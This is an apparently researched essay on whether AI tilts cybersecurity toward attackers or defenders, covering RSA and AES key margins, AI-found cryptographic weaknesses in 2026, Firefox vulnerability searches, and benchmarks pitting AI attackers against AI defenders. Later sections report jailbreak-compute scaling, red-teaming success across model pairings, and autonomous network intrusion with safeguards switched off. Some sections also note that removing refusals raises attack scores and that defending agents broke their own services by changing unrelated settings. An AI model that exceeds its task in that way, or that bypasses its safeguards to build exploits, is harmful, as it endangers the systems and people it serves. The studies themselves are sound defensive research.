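These records came from doing the same calculation more efficiently, which the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* calls "faster engineering, not a math break". The site estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as the record. By the same formula, an attacker with a thousand times the record's computing power could factor numbers of only about 1,170 bits. The user could cancel that gain by adding fewer than 300 bits to the key.

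Old 1,024-bit keys have much less margin. Ivezic reports that Weis said many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor these keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them. The figure of 30 in the table may therefore be too high. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against both attacks.

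Ciphers in which both parties share a secret key can favor the defender even more. If an attacker has to try every key, each bit added to the key doubles the attacker's work. AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key gives the user about 40% more work but makes trying every key take 2^128 times as long.

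None of this protects a message on a computer that an attacker has already broken into. A longer key makes one method of attack so impractical that a sensible attacker will look for another.

### When the attacker finds a better method

The size of the attacker's disadvantage depends on its factoring method. Before the number field sieve, the best general way to factor large numbers was the quadratic sieve. The standard formulas for the two methods, which are only rough guides, imply that switching to the newer one cuts the work by a factor of about 600 for an 896-bit number, 3,400 for 1,024 bits and 800 million for 2,048 bits. As with better attacks on a layered network, the improvement helps the attacker more against a defender who has invested more.

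New methods like these change the success function, so a defender can't work out its safety margin by counting the attacker's computers. But the defender can sometimes recover by adding more defense. If a new attack on a shared-key cipher needed only the square root of the previous number of steps, doubling the key's length would restore the original protection. The 100 layers in the earlier example likewise restore protection against better intruders.

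For other discoveries, no practical increase in key length is enough. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor a number with work that grows roughly with the cube of the number's length, or more slowly. The user's own work grows about as fast, so longer keys would no longer give the user an exponential advantage. The hardware is still far behind the theory. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored this way. The prospect has nevertheless led governments and companies to start moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently.

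Nobody has proved that an ordinary computer cannot factor large numbers quickly. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that public-key encryption, which includes RSA, depends on mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. An AI system that is good at mathematics might therefore threaten encryption in a way that many more computers would not.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

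Early evidence came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers developed with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate post-quantum standard for digital signatures. The other speeds up an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. The model worked on HAWK for about 60 hours and attacked seven of the ten rounds of 128-bit AES, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affected any system in use, and defenders benefited from finding the flaw in HAWK before anyone depended on it.

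On December 2, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rely on different mathematics.

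Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Some outside experts suspect a type of public-key encryption based on elliptic curves, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), but this is unconfirmed. Even if an algorithm were reported "broken", its users wouldn't know whether the attack was practical, because cryptographers use the word for any attack that takes less work than the algorithm is supposed to require, even if it still takes far more than any real computer could do.

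VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration reportedly asked them to pause this work. The NSA has pushed back on reports of such a request, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

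Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Secrecy may therefore delay attacks for only a limited time, and the companies are using that time to replace their own encryption. They have moved the deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems are due earlier. They have also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and begun strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

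Replacing an algorithm takes far more work than lengthening a key because every device and program that uses it has to change, and Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems down. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA announcement saying that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. New encryption protects future messages but not the data that adversaries have already collected.

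Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, responded to the government's announcement before the companies issued their joint statement. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) denied that those foundations were crumbling. People trust codes that have survived attempts to break them, and AI can help researchers both attack codes and design stronger ones. Goldwasser therefore supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, since nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

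Goldwasser recommends choosing key sizes and other settings with enough margin to withstand AI's improvements. This would work against discoveries that reduce the attacker's work but leave it growing exponentially with key size. It would fail against a discovery that removed the exponential growth, as Shor's algorithm did for RSA. Defense would then depend on how quickly defenders can switch algorithms, which *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats as the real measure of readiness.

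The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought AI could hardly have come at a better time for cryptography, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and AI could test the new ones first. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which public-key encryption could be based. Some systems already guard against a single failure by combining an old algorithm with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. Both layers are very strong, but like other layered defenses, this one depends on the layers not failing together.

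## Is AI using up the supply of software flaws?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model favors defenders in the long run only if a program has a limited number of flaws and its defenders can find nearly all of them. An attacker who has found ten flaws still has about a 65% chance of holding at least one zero-day even if the defender, searching independently, has fixed 90% of all the flaws in the program. If the defender has fixed 99%, the chance is about 10%.

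### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla's argument that defenders rarely find the flaws attackers hold, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, starts from how often people report new flaws. If a program begins with a limited number and people keep fixing them, the remaining flaws should take longer and longer to find. In the simplest model of this, the rate of discovery is

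N × b × e^(−bt)

where N is the number of flaws at release, b measures how quickly people find them, and t is the time since release. If reports don't tail off in this way, the supply is effectively unlimited, and two people searching separately will almost never find the same flaw.

Rescorla looked for the decline in a public database, first in four operating systems that had been on the market for roughly three to seven years. None showed a clear downward trend. Rescorla then traced 1,391 flaws back to the releases that introduced them and compared the flaws introduced in 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

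This is weak evidence that the supply was unlimited. Windows NT 4.0 had only 111 recorded flaws, too few to reveal a slow decline, and growth in the number of people searching could have hidden a shrinking supply. Rescorla claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) did find signs of depletion in the operating system OpenBSD, but a larger data set later showed that the depletion was slower and began later than Ozment had estimated.

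If rediscovery is rare, finding flaws could even do harm. A published fix tells every attacker about the flaw, and in the early 2000s many users took months to install one. On Rescorla's assumptions, reporting a flaw reduces the total cost of attacks only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, C_pub is the cost of attacks after publication, and C_priv is the cost of attacks while only attackers know about it. If C_priv is half of C_pub, reporting the flaw is justified only if p is more than two thirds. Automatic updates make reporting easier to justify because they lower C_pub by leaving less time for attacks after publication. If C_pub is a fifth of C_priv, p only has to be more than one sixth.

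In a 2004 mailing-list exchange about *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

The best data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of zero-days, collected by a group of exploit developers between 2002 and 2016. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the risk of this was below 1% in the first 90 days, and that 40% of the flaws became public over the whole period.

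Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The two estimates don't fit together well, because a 6.9-year average implies a loss of about 13% of the stockpile each year if the rate of disclosure is constant. Lawfare also warns that the collection is small and may be unusual. On either estimate, though, the rest of the world used up this group's supply slowly.

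For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 flaws and checked how often two separate parties had reported the same one. Their first version put the duplicate rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated.

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins that credited more than one finder, 2002–2004 | Just under 8% |
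| Ablon and Bogart | Secret flaws that others disclosed within a year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Flaws that two or more parties reported | 12.7% overall: 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

None of these rates is the share of all flaws that defenders had found. Duplicate reports mostly come from people who want the flaw fixed, so they are weak evidence of what attackers find. They also stop once a fix is out, so they miss anyone who would have found the flaw later. This may partly explain why more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. Ablon and Bogart's measure fits the software model better, because it starts with a secret stockpile and tracks how much of it other people find.

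Some rediscoveries also look like more than chance, and this kind of overlap helps defenders. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years before two teams found it within days of each other.

### The price of one more bug

Automated search for software flaws long predates current AI models. One method, fuzzing, means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Between 2016 and 2020, Google used more than 25,000 machines for fuzzing and found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in other open-source software.

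Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how adding machines affects bug discovery, using more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 programs. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. Finding more bugs in the same time is much harder, because each additional bug multiplies the number of machines needed. If each new bug requires twice as many machines as the last, finding ten more requires about a thousand times as many machines.

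Böhme and Falk took records of real runs and rescaled the clock, as though the fuzzer had worked faster, rather than running all these machines. They also assumed that machines can share their results without overhead, so each new bug should actually take even more computing power to find.

This helps a defender whose attacker has the same tool. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines stop finding bugs, so Google runs 2.5 million for a month and fixes the five critical bugs they find. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more. The defender never finds every bug, but each one it fixes makes the next much harder for anyone to find.

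The protection lasts only until someone uses a different tool. One of the flaws that AI later found in Firefox takes only a tiny test page to trigger, yet fuzzers had missed it for years, and another was 20 years old.

### Firefox in 2026

In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in its Firefox browser. It had tried using language models to read its code, but they raised too many false alarms. It succeeded when it gave the model tools to build and run a test for each suspected flaw, which let Mozilla discard any that the model couldn't demonstrate.

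The first large search of Firefox's code used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports, 22 of which described security flaws, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total that month, nearly 20 times the 2025 average, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

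Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger them. But an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take over the browser. Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage, so the attacker has to combine a flaw in the page-handling code with another that escapes the sandbox.

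Fixing only some flaws helps the defender more when an attack requires two types of flaw. Suppose an attacker has found five flaws of each type, and each flaw independently has a 90% chance of having been fixed. The attacker has about a 41% chance of still having a working flaw of a given type, but only a 17% chance of having one of both types. If any one of the ten flaws were enough for an attack, the attacker's chance would be 65%.

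Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. In its account, which resembles OD-scaling, security used to favor attackers because they could spend months of expensive human effort finding one flaw that the defender's machines had missed. Once machines can find every flaw that people can, discovery becomes cheap for both sides and attackers lose that advantage.

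Few people dispute that software flaws are finite, but they disagree over how many remain and whether defenders can reach them. The security company AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the question, accepts in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that flaws are finite but says that the industry is "nowhere near the saturation point". In its view, each better model reveals a new set of flaws that earlier tools could not reach.

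Mozilla supports its optimism with two observations. It has seen no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot. This suggests that the model has no obvious blind spot compared with people, though it may still miss flaws within a category. Mozilla has also seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found. That could mean that no flaws beyond the reach of such researchers exist, or only that this model couldn't find them.

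Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* was more cautious, stating, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs." Mozilla's engineers were still directing the search to particular files and functions rather than covering the whole browser equally.

The engineers also described how one change can remove a whole family of flaws, including those nobody has found. Researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's most privileged process. Instead of fixing each case, Mozilla locked those objects by default. Records of the AI search showed many attempts to use the same route, all of which failed.

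Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe an October experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, worked backward from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The defender's own discovery thus gave the attacker a usable flaw, at least until the update arrived, whereas in the software model a flaw that both sides know about is harmless.

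### Did later models find fewer flaws?

If flaws in Firefox are running out, later models should find fewer, even if they search better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since found 81 previously unreported flaws, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

| Model | Flaws found in Firefox | High severity |
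|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | 81 |

GPT-6 Cyber found 55% fewer high-severity flaws than Mythos Preview. If each later model also found 45% as many as the one before, they would find only about 66 more in total. But an estimate of the total made after the first search would have been badly wrong, because Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws and the next search of mostly the same code found twelve times as many. The jump might be an example of the second wave described earlier, when models become able to find the hard flaws.

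The three searches also differed in ways other than the model. Mozilla improved its own search software between the first two, and attributes the increase to both that and the better model. The companies may have used very different amounts of computing time, and Firefox kept changing. So the drop from 180 to 81 is consistent with depletion, but a shorter search could also have caused it.

The number of fixes in the autumn suggests that the supply of flaws was still large. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities in Firefox at the end of September. A month later, Firefox 159 had 167 security fixes for bugs that Mozilla found with help from OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). That single release had well below April's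 total but more than five times as many fixes as a typical month of 2025. Some of GPT-6 Cyber's 81 flaws may be among the 167.

Security fixes also took up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort in November, compared with about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). The report also says that Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June. These numbers show that Mozilla's prediction had not yet come true by late 2026, but they don't refute it, because clearing a backlog would take a lot of work for a while even if the end were near.

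Firefox is also a favorable case. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) points out that Mozilla has far more staff and money for security than many open-source projects. More than 100 people contributed code to the spring effort. Even if Firefox ran out of flaws, a program that three volunteers maintain could still have many.

### Do different AI tools find the same flaws?

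The Firefox results give a first hint of how much different tools' discoveries overlap, which Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested measuring. Mozilla's April fixes covered the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150 and 41 that outsiders reported. They also covered roughly 37 that other AI models found while running in the same search software, and about as many found by fuzzing and other methods. GPT-6 Cyber found its 81 flaws months later.

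The 81 flaws show that earlier searches missed at least some serious flaws, unless all 81 were in new code. They barely overlap with Mythos's 271, but Mozilla had already fixed those and doesn't count a flaw as new if it was reported before. So the count doesn't show how many of the 271 GPT-6 Cyber would have found.

A better test would be to run GPT-6 Cyber on an old version of Firefox that still had all 271 flaws. If it found 244 of them, it could probably find about 90% of the flaws that such tools can find. If it found 27, its coverage would be closer to 10%, and one AI company's tools would miss most of what another's could find. The first result would reassure a defender whose attacker uses a rival model, but the estimate would be too high if the two models search in similar ways.

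### New code, new flaws

Firefox's programmers change its code every day, but the analysis so far treats it as fixed. Mozilla warns in a footnote to its hopeful April announcement that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, so that bugs grow more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them. It considers human understanding essential for critical software and bases much of its optimism on people having designed Firefox in separate parts that they can reason about.

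New code can keep the supply of flaws from running out. Suppose programmers add 50 flaws a month and defenders find 10% of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws will settle at 500, because defenders then find 50 a month, as many as programmers add.

| New flaws per month | Share that defenders find each month | Flaws remaining | Flaws found per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 500 | 50 |
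| 50 | 20% | 250 | 50 |
| 100 | 20% | 500 | 100 |
| 10 | 20% | 50 | 10 |

Doubling the defenders' ability halves the number of remaining flaws, but if AI also helps programmers write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the number returns to 500. In the last row, defenders catch 40 of the original 50 new flaws before release. Mozilla intends to do something similar by having AI check each change to Firefox as programmers submit it.

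The last column shows how security statistics can mislead. In the first two rows, defenders find the same number of flaws each month even though one program has twice as many left. Once defenders have cleared the old backlog, the number of fixes reflects how fast new flaws arrive and is almost useless for estimating how many remain. The age of each flaw would be more informative. The 15- and 20-year-old bugs among Mozilla's finds clearly came from the old stock. If fixes continued at the same pace but nearly all of them were for code less than a year old, that would be good evidence that the old stock was running out.

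### More than 100,000 flaws

The number of software flaws recorded worldwide does not yet suggest that the supply is running out. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

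Part of any such increase can come from changes in how companies count flaws. These totals usually count CVEs, the public identifiers for known flaws, and companies have a lot of freedom in assigning them. Firefox 150, released in April, had 41 CVE entries, three of which bundled 316 bugs that Mozilla had found internally. Listing those bugs separately would have brought the total to 354. Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to assign a CVE to a flaw they find themselves.

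Even a perfect count of discovered flaws would not measure how many remain. The count also covers all software, including programs that nobody had searched carefully before, so the worldwide total could keep rising even if one heavily searched browser had few flaws left to find.

According to VulnCheck, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total has grown, that share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026 so far, against fewer than 700 in 2025. If AI were mainly adding flaws too obscure or too difficult for attackers to use, the share should have fallen.

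The 1.4% figure reflects which flaws attackers thought were worth the effort to exploit, not how many they could exploit. That effort is shrinking. Ablon and Bogart found that human experts took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and developed 948 working exploits that give an attacker greater control of a machine. At 22 days each, one person would need about 57 years to develop that many.

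## What do tests of AI attackers against AI defenders show?

Counts of flaws and exploits show what attackers and defenders have achieved, but not how an attacker's chances change as both sides gain capability. Experimenters can measure that by rerunning a contest with larger budgets on both sides, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did with language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

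Most of the contests involve classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email. The attacker alters a text so that the classifier mislabels it, but without changing the text's correct category. The defender uses adversarial training, which means attacking its own model and then training it on the altered texts.

In each training round, the researchers added 200 newly altered texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacker's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

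Without this training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On movie reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool.

### When both sides double their computing

Both sides in these contests invest the same thing, computing power. For each size of model, Howe and colleagues plotted how much computing the defender spent on adversarial training against how much an attacker then needed for a 2% chance of success on one text. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

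A = c × D^s

where D is the defender's computing, A is the attacker's, and c is a constant. The required ratio is then

A / D = c × D^(s − 1)

If s is 1, the required ratio is constant, so equal growth on both sides leaves the attacker's success rate unchanged. If s is below 1, the ratio falls as D grows, which is offensive scaling. For example, if s is 0.5 and the defender doubles its training, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much computing to keep its 2% success rate. If the attacker also doubles its computing, its success rate rises above 2%.

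On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size. It was even lower when the attacker used a kind of attack the defender had not trained against.

The line's slope is more informative here than its height, because the two sides' costs cover different things. The defender's cost is for training once, while the attacker's recurs with every text it alters. An attacker with a 2% success rate also has to try 50 texts on average to succeed once, at 50 times the plotted cost. Counting the attacker's cost per success raises the whole line but does not change its slope.

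The result also fits the ratio form. Howe and colleagues found that, before adversarial training, the attacker's odds of success grow roughly as a power of its computing, A^a. If adversarial training divides those odds by D^d, the slope s equals d/a, so a slope below 1 means the attacker's exponent, a, is larger than the defender's, d.

### Why larger models might favor the defender

A defender can also switch to a larger model. In the plot, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so attacking them takes more compute relative to defending them. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attack will eventually take more compute than defense, even if the line for each model has a slope below 1.

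Part of the reason is that larger models need fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of resistance. Suppose a model ten times as large needs half as many rounds. Each round takes about ten times as much compute, so the defender uses five times as much in total. The attacker has to run the larger model at every step of its attack, so it uses ten times as much. The required ratio of attacker compute to defender compute therefore doubles.

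More training and larger models can shift the balance in opposite directions. If s is 0.5 and the defender spends 100 times as much on training the same model, the attacker needs ten times as much computing, so the required ratio falls to a tenth. If the defender also switches to a model whose line is 30 times as high, the attacker needs 300 times the original amount, and the required ratio triples. If the new line is only five times as high, the attacker needs 50 times the original amount, and the ratio falls by half. The long-run prediction therefore depends on how quickly the lines keep rising as models grow.

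If defenders did eventually gain the advantage, the result would look like OD-scaling. But they would have gained it by moving to models that take more resources to attack, rather than by closing every gap, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender does.

The plot includes only the computing used for adversarial training, not the computing used to build the model. In one of the comparisons, the model's original training used 100,000 times as much computing as its adversarial training. A developer that wanted a larger model anyway would get the extra resistance with almost no additional computing, but building one just to resist attacks would take an enormous amount. Howe and colleagues also point out that more capable models are more attractive targets.

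Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested how much more computation it takes to attack larger chat models. They used three methods to make the models comply with harmful requests, and measured the computation each method needed to succeed half the time. The table gives the results for one family of models, in trillions of operations.

| Attack method | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
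|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | 20 | 174 | 400 | 20 times |
| Intermediate | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Cheapest | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The largest of these models takes about 14 times as much computing to run as the smallest. Much of the 20-fold increase may therefore come from each try taking more computing, rather than from the attacker needing more tries.

An attacker can also choose the method that needs the fewest resources, and its requirements rose less than threefold. Howe and colleagues' plot uses the same type of attack as the most resource-intensive one here, so it may overstate how much a larger model protects against an attacker with a choice. Adversarial training could make up for some of that missing protection, since Howe and colleagues found that training against a strong attack also protected models against a weaker one.

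But more training doesn't always add protection. In another family of models, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the attack requiring the least compute took 52 trillion operations after one stage of training, but only 26 trillion after two more stages that had other goals. A defender's total training compute is therefore a poor measure of how much it devotes to defense.

The experiments by Howe and colleagues have other limits. Their largest model is far smaller than today's leading models, so the prediction extends the trend a long way. They measured the balance on classifiers, where success is easy to define, rather than on models that write answers or take actions. They also tested only one defense. Generating training examples with less compute could raise the slope, and developers can add other protections, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

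*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. Attack success depended on the gap in general capability between the two models, and it fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

### The same model on both sides

Attacks on computer systems involve more steps than fooling a classifier. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in 23 hacking matches. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. One agent on each team tried to break into the opponent's machine while another tried to fix the flaws in its own team's machine. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

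With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack: breaking into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defense: patching at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defense: patching a flaw and keeping the service fully available | 23.9% |
| Defense: both of these, with no intrusion | 15.2% |

Defense looks much easier than attack if the defender only has to make one patch. If it must also keep its service running, attack and defense succeed at about the same rate, and if it must keep out every intruder as well, attack appears easier. The sample is too small to show whether attack and defense really differ under the two stricter standards.

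Defending agents often disrupted their own machines by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. This decided most of the eleven matches that had a winner. In ten of them, according to the published scores, both teams earned the same number of attack points, and the team whose service stayed available longer won.

A fourth measure, the share of machines that stayed free of intruders, favors defense even more than the first. Attackers broke into 13 of the 46 machines, so the share was 72%. Many of the others were safe because the attacker failed, not because the defender had fixed anything. A better attacker could therefore lower this figure quickly, even if the defender patched as well as before.

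The right measure depends on what the defender needs. A company that holds secret files might accept an hour of downtime to keep an intruder out, but a hospital might not, because shutting down its own systems could do as much harm as an attack.

The match rules affected both sides. Each match lasted 15 minutes, which was too short for many multi-step attacks. Defenders started with full administrative access, while attackers had only the machine's address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents.

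Even a fair match between equally capable models would measure the balance at only one level of capability. To measure how the balance changes as both sides improve, researchers would have to repeat the match with a stronger model on each side.

### Exploiting and patching known flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested attack and defense separately, using 40 real flaws from 25 software systems. Agents had three tasks: finding a flaw without help, exploiting a flaw the researchers described, and patching a described flaw. A patch counted only if it stopped a known exploit and the system still passed its tests and health checks. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

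| Model | Tools | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | OpenAI Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3-high | Custom | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI Codex | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Custom | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Custom | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Custom | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

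Whether a model was better at attack or defense depended heavily on its tools. With OpenAI's programming tools, o3-high patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. With simpler tools built by Zhang and colleagues, it did about equally well at both. The researchers suggest that programming tools help agents edit code, which is most of the work of patching, but help less with exploits.

Refusals may also have lowered some of the attack scores. The two agents using OpenAI's tools refused to proceed 14.1% and 11.2% of the time on safety grounds. An attacker who removed those safeguards would not face these refusals.

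An attacker can still win with an exploitation rate of 47.5% against a patching rate of 90%, because it can try every flaw that remains. Suppose both sides know about all the flaws in a system. The defender has a 90% chance of fixing each one, and the attacker has a 47.5% chance of being able to exploit each one that remains. The attacker then has a 39% chance of getting in if the system starts with ten flaws, and a 91% chance if it starts with 50.

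Both sides were also bad at finding flaws. If o3-high, with OpenAI's tools, searched independently for each side, each would find five of the 40 flaws, and the defender would patch 90% of those it found. On average, 4.4 of the attacker's five flaws would still be zero-days. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, growth on both sides helps the attacker at this early stage. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, as the searches of Firefox showed.

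The high patching rates may also depend on how thoroughly researchers check the patches. Zhang and colleagues caution that some patches may break other parts of the code or only partly remove the flaw. *PatchBench* (2026) used stricter checks on 213 tasks. Four agents stopped the original crash in 96–98% of cases, but only 42–59% of their patches passed every check. Raising the budget for each task soon stopped helping. Extra computing alone may therefore do little for a defender whose agents write plausible but incorrect patches.

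Two more studies examined smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In February 2026, OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, a test containing 120 flaws from past security reviews. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best agent found 45.6% of the flaws, and that the best score for exploiting a selected group of them was 72.2%. Hints raised one exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. An agent told which mechanism was broken scored 90.2% on patching, which required the contract to keep passing its original tests.

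With hints, agents could therefore carry out most of the attacks and most of the repairs. EVMbench concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle. If so, AI that was better at finding them would help both sides, and the balance would depend on which side found each flaw first. Timing matters especially for smart contracts because an attack can take the money immediately and irreversibly.

Peng and colleagues doubted this conclusion, partly because models might have seen the old flaws during training. They collected 22 thefts that happened after the models were released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws behind these thefts, but none of the five agents produced a profitable attack on any of them, even with six hours for each. Real attackers had already exploited all 22, so the agents failed because of their own limits rather than the strength of the defense.

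These tests took place in February and March 2026, and later models are much better at attack. Peng and colleagues did not test patching, so their results don't show which side would gain more from such progress.

### Why an attack-only test cannot reveal the balance

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Reviewers had checked the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, AISI had reported the first successful attack by a model on a much smaller and weaker network.

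Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

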